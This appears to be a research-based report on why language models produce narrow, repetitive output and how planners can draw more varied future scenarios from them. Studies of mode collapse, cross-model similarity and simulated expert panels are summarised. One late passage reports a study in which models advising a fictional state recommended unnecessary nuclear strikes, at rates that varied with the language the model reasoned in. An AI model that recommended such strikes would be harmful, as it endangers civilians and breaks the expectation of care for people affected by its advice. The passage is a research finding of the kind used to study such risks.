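If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives the new probabilities.

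| Future | Before | After | Chance that ten draws miss it, before | Chance that ten draws miss it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 50% | 78% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Recession | 30% | 17% | 3% | 16% |
| Renting replaces buying | 20% | 5% | 11% | 60% |

The model can still generate the rental future, but the team now needs 59 draws instead of 14 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

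To test whether raters favour familiar text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more familiar answer in a pair more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure familiarity. These estimates are evidence that the bias exists, but they do not give the exponent directly, because they use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because β varies between training runs. The exponent of 3 is therefore only an illustration.

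### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a model diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. That standard suits planners better, because a future that almost never appears is as useless to them as one that cannot appear.

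The formula turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues take two answers that have equal probability under the reference model and give one of them 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, that answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, a rare answer keeps its low share. The rental future would need β·log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92β, more reward than steady growth to become as common, and raters have no reason to award exactly that bonus.

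GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add the bonus automatically to every answer above a quality threshold. In one test, they trained a small model to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With the bonus, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs that settled on 2 show that real training can depart from the formula, which describes only where perfect training would end.

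*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. This fits the formula fairly well. With a weak penalty, small differences in reward determine which futures the assistant produces, while a strong penalty keeps those futures in the reference model's proportions, so neither setting makes a rare but equally good future common.

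### Where models lose their variety

The formula describes only part of post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. They then use preference training, and often also reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers from Olmo 3, a family of open models, after each stage of post-training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories and contested questions, and compared them by embedding similarity, which scores how close two texts are in meaning. The version of Olmo that writes out its reasoning lost 62% of the base model's variety in the imitation stage and another 4% in preference training, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning.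 The version that answers directly lost 38%, 23% and 5% in the same three stages. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

The reasoning version was trained to imitate text from only two other models, while the direct version learned from a broader mix. The direct version started its imitation stage from the reasoning version, which had already lost variety, and recovered a median of 40% of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where variety disappears. The breadth of the data is a likely cause, but the two versions differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

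Wording can become more varied while content narrows. On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A planner skimming a batch of drafts could easily mistake new phrasing for new futures. But the loss of variety came with better writing, according to a language model judge that preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

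Some of the lost variety was also mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. Nobody can sort scenarios into correct and incorrect this way, so it is harder to tell how much of the narrowing is an improvement.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) look for the origin of the problem in the base model. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after the imitation stage, and later stages added little further similarity. They then put the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, through a short imitation stage of their own. The training data included 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The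 trained model still tended to repeat a particular image for four of the five topics.

When Fortier and colleagues added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model never used that comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. But a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results limit that claim, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. They also got base models to give similarly repetitive answers through prompting alone.

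These studies disagree about how much variety the base model had to lose. Fortier and colleagues think the repetition was already latent in the base model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues measured a large decline in variety from the base model. The results of Zhang and colleagues also support a decline. On poems by Tülu 3, another open model, their diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the fall came before preference training, the first stage at which raters' liking for familiar text could affect the model, so Zhang and colleagues' theory explains the smaller part of the fall.

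The way researchers prompt a base model probably explains some of the disagreement. A base model continues a request in many formats, so its answers count as varied until a prompt fixes the format. The results are compatible if pretraining largely determines which answers are most likely and post-training determines how much more likely they are than the rest.

### Rare answers in a million poems

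The largest of these experiments suggests that rare answers survive post-training. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, used language models to turn the combinations into 70,680 prompts, and gave these to 16 open models. The models wrote about 1.1 million poems, with much repetition. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

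Yet even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. The models just used most of their rhymes very rarely. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models can produce varied work but avoid doing so, which is why they call them lazy. That description fits the mathematics, in which rare answers become less likely but not impossible.

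The comparison with people is rough, because the human collection contained only 1,442 poems, all by published poets. The study also counts words and rhymes, which can vary while the meaning converges, as the Olmo results show. Most importantly for planners, the variety emerged across tens of thousands of different prompts, so it gives little evidence of what happens when someone repeats a single request. Matthews and Hamilton advise users who want diverse material to ask for it explicitly and avoid open-ended requests.

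### Temperature, lists and stated probabilities

Raising the temperature flattens sharpened probabilities, but the software applies it to each token, not to whole futures. In the furniture example, a temperature of 3 applied to whole futures would undo the cubing and restore 50%, 30% and 20%. Applied to each token, a setting that high would also make wrong words more likely in every sentence, and the text would become incoherent. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that answers to open-ended requests remained similar even at high temperatures. They traced part of this similarity to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply.

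Another option is to ask for several answers in one reply, so that the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for a list brings the typical list, just as a request for one scenario brings the typical scenario. A team that asks for four contrasting futures may therefore get four that differ from each other, but get the same four the next time it asks. That may not matter to a single team, but it could narrow the range of scenarios across departments that share a prompt.

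Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. Their prompt requests five responses sampled at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. The typical reply to such a request should resemble the spread of answers that the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. When they asked for a state directly, the model mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

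On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests. With Tülu 3, it preserved 67% of the base model's variety after preference training, while direct requests preserved 24%. This counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. They tested switching off the model's written reasoning, which restored almost no variety.

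The advantage over a plain list is smaller. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list produced nearly the whole gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories, which are the closest of the three to scenarios. Adding probabilities raised the rating for stories by 0.3 points.

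*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which also asks the model to state probabilities for its answers, did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers per reply, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively. A plain request may be enough when a model can work through a known set of answers, such as the US states, but no such set exists for futures.

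Both kinds of list can lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models lost less quality, and that their quality improved in a variant where the model reasons first.

The "probability" of a joke can only mean how often such a joke comes up, but the probability of a scenario could also mean how likely its events are. A request for scenarios with probabilities below 0.10 may therefore produce improbable futures instead of plausible ones that people seldom write about. A planning team could avoid this ambiguity by asking for plausible futures that few published reports describe. If it does use probabilities, it should delete them before anyone mistakes them for forecasts.

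### Changing the model

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model, the guide model, to write a short guiding text for each request. They reward the guide model when the resulting answers are good, different from each other and unlike the usual ones. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, 64 attempts per request produced an average of 22.8 answers that met all three conditions, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. With the same guide model, four commercial models it had not been trained on gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher judged quality. The drawback is that a planning team would need access to the trained guide model and someone to run it.

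Other methods alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identify weights that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and increase them. They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked for words as unrelated as possible, each unaltered model drew about a quarter of its words from the ten it used most often. Increasing the weights cut that share by 10 percentage points.

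The gains were much smaller for longer answers. Similarity between one model's answers fell by 2.4% when it was asked for new uses for everyday objects, and by 5.5% when it was asked to invent game-show challenges. Across the comparisons, 720 human raters generally found the altered models' ideas more original but their uses for objects less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 3 percentage points, and an attempt to spare the weights that matter for MMLU lowered accuracy slightly further. That loss matters for planning because a scenario with wrong facts about the present is a poor test of a plan.

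*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers back into the finished assistant. On questions with many right answers, the method increased variety while keeping most answers correct, and it also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. Like the method of Schapiro and colleagues, it requires access to the weights, so a team that uses Claude or GPT through a website cannot apply it.

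### From stories to scenarios

The measured gains are hard to compare because the researchers used different models, tasks and scores, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) observes that most evaluations test diversity or quality but not both. Nearly all the tests involve poems, stories, jokes, short factual answers or word tasks, and none measured a set of planning scenarios. A story about the last star going out adds variety to a collection of fiction, but planners would discard an equivalent scenario as implausible or irrelevant. A method that doubles the diversity of stories might therefore add much less to the range of a scenario set.

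Abdelwahed and colleagues generate scenarios with a search program, Polyscene, instead of a language model. An analyst specifies the actors, the possible events and the rules that connect them. Polyscene then returns one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage. In one case study, it started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events and returned eight scenarios. Three wars broke out among those countries in the next five years, and each matches the ending of one of the scenarios. The study appeared after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries and rules.

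The range of Polyscene's scenarios depends on what the analyst puts in. In a second case study, on shipping, its scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. A language model can suggest events that nobody has written into a set of rules, but Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that its narratives often become inconsistent.

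If a future is absent from n independent drafts, a team can be 95% confident that the language model writes it less than about 3/n of the time in response to that prompt. If none of 20 drafts has Poles renting their furniture, that upper limit is roughly 14%, and with 60 drafts it is 5%. If the model wrote that future in one draft out of ten, 20 drafts would still miss it 12% of the time. The team could ask for that future directly to see whether the model can write it, but only if the team had already thought of renting.

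## Adding more models and personas: how much variety they bring

If one model never mentions Poles renting their furniture, a planning team can put the same request to other models, or ask the same model to answer as a landlord, an economist and a climate campaigner. Both approaches resemble consulting several people, but they widen the range of scenarios only if the models or personas favour different futures.

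Suppose model i writes the rental future in a share pᵢ of its drafts. A team that takes k drafts from each of n models misses that future with probability

(1 − p₁)ᵏ × (1 − p₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − pₙ)ᵏ

If five models each write the rental future in 10% of their drafts, four drafts from each will miss it 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. Twenty drafts from any one of them would have the same chance of missing it. But if one model writes it half the time and the other four never do, the average is still 10%, and the panel misses it only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the time. A team that used only one of those four models would miss it however many drafts the team requested. Using several models therefore helps most when one model omits futures that another includes, and adds little if they all omit the same ones.

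### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' answers are. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot and selected 100 for the experiment. About 22% of the full collection was speculative or hypothetical, including a question about how AI will reshape human interaction over 50 years. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with a common sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

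Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The researchers averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

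Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same slogan for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, those 50 came from about eight different models on average.

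Rewording the request made little difference to how similar the answers were. In a further test with 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining several models may not produce real diversity. They could not establish why the models converge. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, training on text from other models, and post-training, which narrows each model's output separately.

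### A fairer comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret unless we know how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Two scenarios for the Polish furniture market would both mention Poland, stores, customers and 2035, even if sales doubled in one and collapsed in the other. They would look similar compared with a random pair of texts, such as a scenario and a birthday poem.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and test it on the original answers of 43 models. They used two methods to find pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. For 50 requests, they used software to group the answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea of 100 answers per request without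 using embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different groups | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

Similarity scores between models range from 0.71 to 0.82, so the lowest of these is barely above the level for different ideas. A planner who rejected every scenario scoring above 0.8 against another would throw out some that differed in substance.

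Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so models do repeat themselves. But any group of writers repeats some ideas, and the remaining gap doesn't show whether models do so more than people, because neither study has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

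The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same weakness, because nobody has measured what it would be for 25 writers who think independently. The count would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 of the 25, as in a random 50 answers, if the models were interchangeable. Eight lies between these extremes.

### The dispute over metaphors for time

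*Artificial Hivemind* includes a two-dimensional plot of metaphors about time from 25 models. The answers appear to form just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models, collecting 750 answers. They found that such a plot preserves only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so distinct groups can overlap.

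Claude Fable 5 then recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, many of them rare. The effective number, meaning how many equally common comparisons would give the same variety, was 6.2. In the original data from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

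The answers contained one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. Much of the variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% chose a river, and the effective number of metaphors fell to 1.9. If the same pattern held for scenarios, a planning team that took one story from each of several models would mostly get the same story, while asking for a list of possible futures would reveal more of the alternatives.

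Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour the image may be reproducing human habits accurately.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the request, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This persona had the largest effect on the embeddings. Effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in, rose from 44 to 120 across the pooled answers. The effective number of ideas rose much less, from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. That count is also uncertain because the labelling model failed to classify 39–45% of answers under the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% before. Among the answers it could classify, the share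 of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers, and that embedding similarity may miss some of their variety. They argue that developers should preserve variety during training so that users do not have to find the right settings themselves. But they tested only one alternative sampling method and did not test any changes to training.

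The central measurement holds despite the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their own, mostly newer models, and they agree that one metaphor dominates. Their objections to the two clusters, the 0.8 threshold and the case for relying on changes to training are sound. Neither paper shows whether models are more alike than people, because that would require responses from people.

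### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

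Without the instruction to use one word, oak still came first in 95% of replies, so the instruction did not cause this concentration. Small models did not cause it either, since replies from the 87 models from major developers were at least as concentrated as those from the full group.

Parikh also compares the models with American students who listed members of a category in earlier studies. In 18 of the 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. When each model counted once, as each student did, the effective number of answers across the 14 categories with full data was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

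This comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could and did so around 2004. One of the two exceptions was the request for a country, where 66% of the students named the United States while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. People with the same background can share a blind spot that a model lacks, so a ministry's own staff are not necessarily a more varied panel.

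Models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, up from four with the plain request, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. A team that asks several models for a surprising future may likewise get the same one from each.

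Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". That describes one-word answers well but may be too pessimistic for scenarios. Models tend to answer "Name a tree" with a typical example, but a scenario combines dozens of choices, so models that begin with the same driver may still reach different outcomes. The census is good evidence that models have similar defaults, but only weak evidence about how much their scenario sets overlap.

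It also reports that models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict, so a panel of models from three developers is a better choice than three versions of GPT. Lightly trained models and those tuned to play characters gave the most unusual answers, although some were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Turning on written reasoning made the answers of 22 of 25 models more conventional. A team could therefore collect initial ideas with reasoning off and turn it on later to check whether a scenario is consistent.

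### One model in the role of many experts

Personas are cheaper than extra models, and researchers have used them to imitate the Delphi study, an established way of consulting experts. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends back a summary of their answers, and the experts reconsider or answer new questions over several rounds. Because they never meet, a senior or forceful member has less influence over the others. Delphi studies usually aim for consensus, which is more useful for making an estimate than for finding neglected futures.

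*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a Delphi study without human participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the facilitator and either 5 or 15 experts on the future of generative AI. A program gave each expert a random nationality, education, career and specialism. The researchers wrote the first questions. The experts answered these in words and then rated follow-up statements from 1 to 5, and the facilitator turned the results into new questions. Software deleted questions that were too similar. Each run lasted five rounds, whether or not the experts agreed, because the goal was to generate ideas.

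Across 12 runs, the final summaries covered 14 themes. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration appeared in all 12, economic disparities in 11, and regulation and technical innovation in ten each. Tripling the number of experts from five to 15 hardly widened the coverage, with the average rising from 7.5 themes per run to 7.7. Themes are a coarse measure, however, and some runs contained ideas that the others lacked. One run produced a proposal for "AI embassies", neutral places for countries to cooperate, and another produced a prediction of "AI refugees", skilled people who move to countries with better technology.

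No expert in any run raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival or become conscious, and most treated wider adoption as desirable. The constructive wording of the opening questions partly explains this, just as a retailer's expansion plan can carry over into every scenario. The model's knowledge was also about 15 months out of date, and changing an expert's nationality could not update it. The study suggests using different models, giving the experts different documents to read, or adding human participants.

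*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated experts with real ones. In 2021, twenty specialists, including architects, futurologists and science fiction authors, rated the likelihood of 23 scenarios for the office of the future. Two years later, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to play each specialist and rate the same scenarios on a scale from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely).

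The two panels' average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 and fell on the same side of zero for 18 of the 23 scenarios. But the simulated experts disagreed with each other much less than the people did. The standard deviation of the ratings for a scenario averaged 0.47 among the simulated experts and 1.13 among the people. The simulated experts chose "very unlikely" only once in 420 ratings, while the people chose it 41 times. With more background in the prompt, the correlation between the panels' averages fell to 0.45.

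Mueller and colleagues then named the individual specialists in the prompt and asked ChatGPT to draw on their published work. The ratings of these "digital twins" correlated at only 0.11 with those of the people they represented. The model could roughly reproduce the panel's average opinion but not the differences between its members, and a planner who wants a wider range needs those differences. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may play these roles better, but they would still lack the specialists' unpublished experience.

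The simulated panel contributed more through its writing than its ratings. ChatGPT produced three variations on each of ten scenarios. Two researchers both considered eight of the 30 variations innovative or very innovative, and many of the rest obvious. ChatGPT also explained every rating, while the human raters commented on about a quarter of theirs. The human comments were shorter but more likely to question an assumption behind the scenario.

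### Why agreement among personas is weak evidence

If five simulated experts all name a trade war as the main threat to the Polish plan, the team may think it has five opinions. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to name a threat that belongs in the plan as one that does not. Agreement among five independent experts multiplies the odds that the threat belongs there by 2⁵, or 32. If the five personas only repeat one judgement in different voices, their agreement multiplies the odds by 2.

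Actual personas fall in between, because a role can bring out knowledge the model would not otherwise use, and random sampling also changes the answers. But nobody knows how far the odds should move. Different models are probably better than different personas in this respect, although the census suggests that they are also far from independent. Models that make the same errors could also create false confidence in a forecast.

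Telling personas to argue does not solve the lack of variety. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The prompt told the experts to be critical and not to converge too quickly, and the study's simulated workshops produced more than 250,000 words of transcripts in total. But the panel had to reach a consensus on every item. It settled on 15 drivers, each with three possible values, and on scores for how strongly each value of one driver supports or hinders each value of another.

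Those drivers allow 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. A program used the scores to simulate 10,000 pathways to 2050, adding random disturbances so they would not all follow the panel's central judgement. Ten simulated stakeholders, including representatives of industry and civil society, then discussed four of the pathways and chose one. The simulation can produce combinations that nobody on the panel had in mind, which is an advantage over asking the personas for stories. But it cannot introduce a driver that the panel left out, and the final stage discards the range of pathways in favour of a compromise.

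Ross and Ross did not compare the results with those of a human panel. They mention, as an alternative, a "council-of-AIs" that uses a different model for each expert. A planning team could use such a council and keep its disagreements, for example by building one scenario on the majority's view of a driver and another on the dissenter's.

### Testing whether a panel adds anything

A team can check the benefit of a panel on its own question by comparing equal numbers of drafts, because a larger batch usually contains more futures whatever its source. It could request 30 drafts from one model, ten from each of three models, and ten from each of three personas of the first model. A colleague who does not know the source of each draft would then sort all 90 by what happens in them. Sorting by hand avoids a problem with embeddings, which can make different ideas look alike because they share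 a topic, or make the same idea look new because it is phrased differently.

The team should look first at futures that only one source produced. The two extra models are worth keeping if they produce a rental boom and a collapse in home building that appear in none of the first model's 30 drafts. The team can drop a persona that changes only the tone. A single batch may differ by chance, so the comparison is worth repeating before the team settles on a panel. A future that every source produced may be worth a scenario, but the team needs evidence from outside the models, such as housing data or a conversation with a Polish landlord, before treating it as more plausible than the others.

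## Looking for missing futures: what the training text favours

Adding models does not help if they all give too little weight to the same future. For example, if hardly anyone has written about laws that make furniture retailers buy back what they sell, models trained on the same text may all give almost no weight to a future in which Poland passes one, even before post-training. This is the effect of a training-data prior, and the remedies for mode collapse do little to correct it.

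### When varied sampling is not enough

In the earlier example, mode collapse cut the share of drafts in which Poles rent their furniture from 20% to 5%, and a method that completely reversed the collapse would restore the 20%. If the buy-back law appeared in only 0.01% of drafts before the collapse, the same method would restore only that share, and the team would need about 30,000 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing the law at least once. Verbalized sampling has the same limit, because at best it recovers the spread of answers the model learned in pretraining.

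Users of an open model can look for the cause of a missing future by requesting drafts from both the base model and the assistant. If the future is common in the base model's drafts but rare in the assistant's, post-training probably suppressed it. If it is rare in both, the training text is the more likely cause. Developers seldom release the base versions of commercial models, so most planners can only ask the assistant directly for the missing future. A detailed and plausible story about the buy-back law would mean that the model had the material but seldom used it. A vague or mistaken story would mean that the team needs documents, or people who know the subject.

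A prior can come from the subjects people have written about, the languages and institutions they wrote in, and the date the training text ends.

### Drama in the text, calm in the assistant

People write about what interests them, so a war that nearly happened may fill more pages than decades of uneventful trade. A model trained on such text might therefore write too many dramatic futures. At least one base model did so in fiction, but the assistant built from it wrote too few.

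In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of Olmo, from the base model to the finished assistant, continue the openings of human-written stories. Software then labelled the main emotion of each sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the approximate shares of sentences by main emotion were as follows.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | Finished assistant |
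|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Li and colleagues think the base model's excess probably reflects the amount of emotionally charged writing on the web. Post-training then pushed the level below that of human writing, though sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the imitation stage. The assistant also changed topic in more even steps than human authors did, and its continuations varied less with the kind of story. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between three collections of human stories, but by only 3.3 points between the assistant's continuations of them.

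If scenarios follow the same pattern as these stories, a planner who guards against alarmist training text may miss the opposite fault, a set of scenarios in which every transition is smooth. They may not follow it, because planners usually ask for disruption, while the models only had to continue the stories. Recurring elements also don't always come from the pretraining text. According to Li and colleagues, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* traces the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data instead.

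A model may even ignore material included in its prompt. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models a list of 200 story elements, covering events, style, characters and settings, and asked them to pick 20 for a story. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions, with the list reordered every time. When the instruction stressed quality, GPT-5 used only 113 of the 200 elements, with an effective number of 42, while Qwen-Max used all 200, with an effective number between 120 and 130. Some of Qwen-Max's variety may come from choosing almost at random, since two of its selections shared about three elements on average, compared with two for purely random selections and nearly ten for GPT-5.

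The 87 elements that GPT-5 never used were in the prompt, so a failure to recall them cannot explain their absence. A planner who pastes in a list of neglected drivers should therefore assign one to each scenario rather than let the model choose. Jung and colleagues also gave GPT-5 an optimistic and a pessimistic instruction. GPT-5 favoured clearly different elements under each, but the variety scores were nearly equal, so a planner could not tell from such a score which futures are missing.

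### Whose futures the text describes

Pink (2025), in *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, comments as an anthropologist on a conversation among several models, including Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, about how AI could help researchers understand life in 2050. Pink found the conversation optimistic and largely concerned with sustainability. It included warnings against expecting technology to solve social problems, but the models still proposed technological solutions. They treated indigenous knowledge mainly as extra training data, whereas Pink would prefer indigenous people to lead the work.

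Pink thought the models sounded like computer scientists. The amount each field has written may not explain this, since social scientists have also written a great deal about the future. Pink wonders whether models resemble the people who build them. This is one expert's reading of one conversation, and a question about how AI can help invites hopeful answers about technology.

The effect of language is easier to measure. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised an invented nuclear power on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. When the nuclear power was already winning and did not need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in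 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones.

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet with an English prompt, 93% of runs resulted in a launch when the model was told to reason in English, compared with 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

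Touchent suggests that the vocabulary of Japanese text reflects the atomic bombings, for example in a single word for a piano that survived the bomb. But Touchent could not inspect the training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. French also cut Claude Sonnet's rate of unnecessary strikes to zero, which Japanese history cannot explain. Five models showed no language effect, four of them because they launched almost every time in every language.

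A team planning for Poland could request some drafts in Polish and tell the model to reason in Polish too. Any new futures would be worth following up, but if none appear, the team has learned little, because the model may be writing its usual English scenarios in Polish. No published test appears to compare whole scenario sets across languages, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Cut-off dates and distant years

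A training cut-off leaves a model without later facts, and may also lead it to underweight recent ones. Writers discuss an important event for years, so a change that began a few months before the cut-off has left far less text than an older one of equal importance. A search tool can supply the missing news, but the model's predictions still reflect the older commentary. This is plausible, but no one seems to have directly measured its effect on scenarios.

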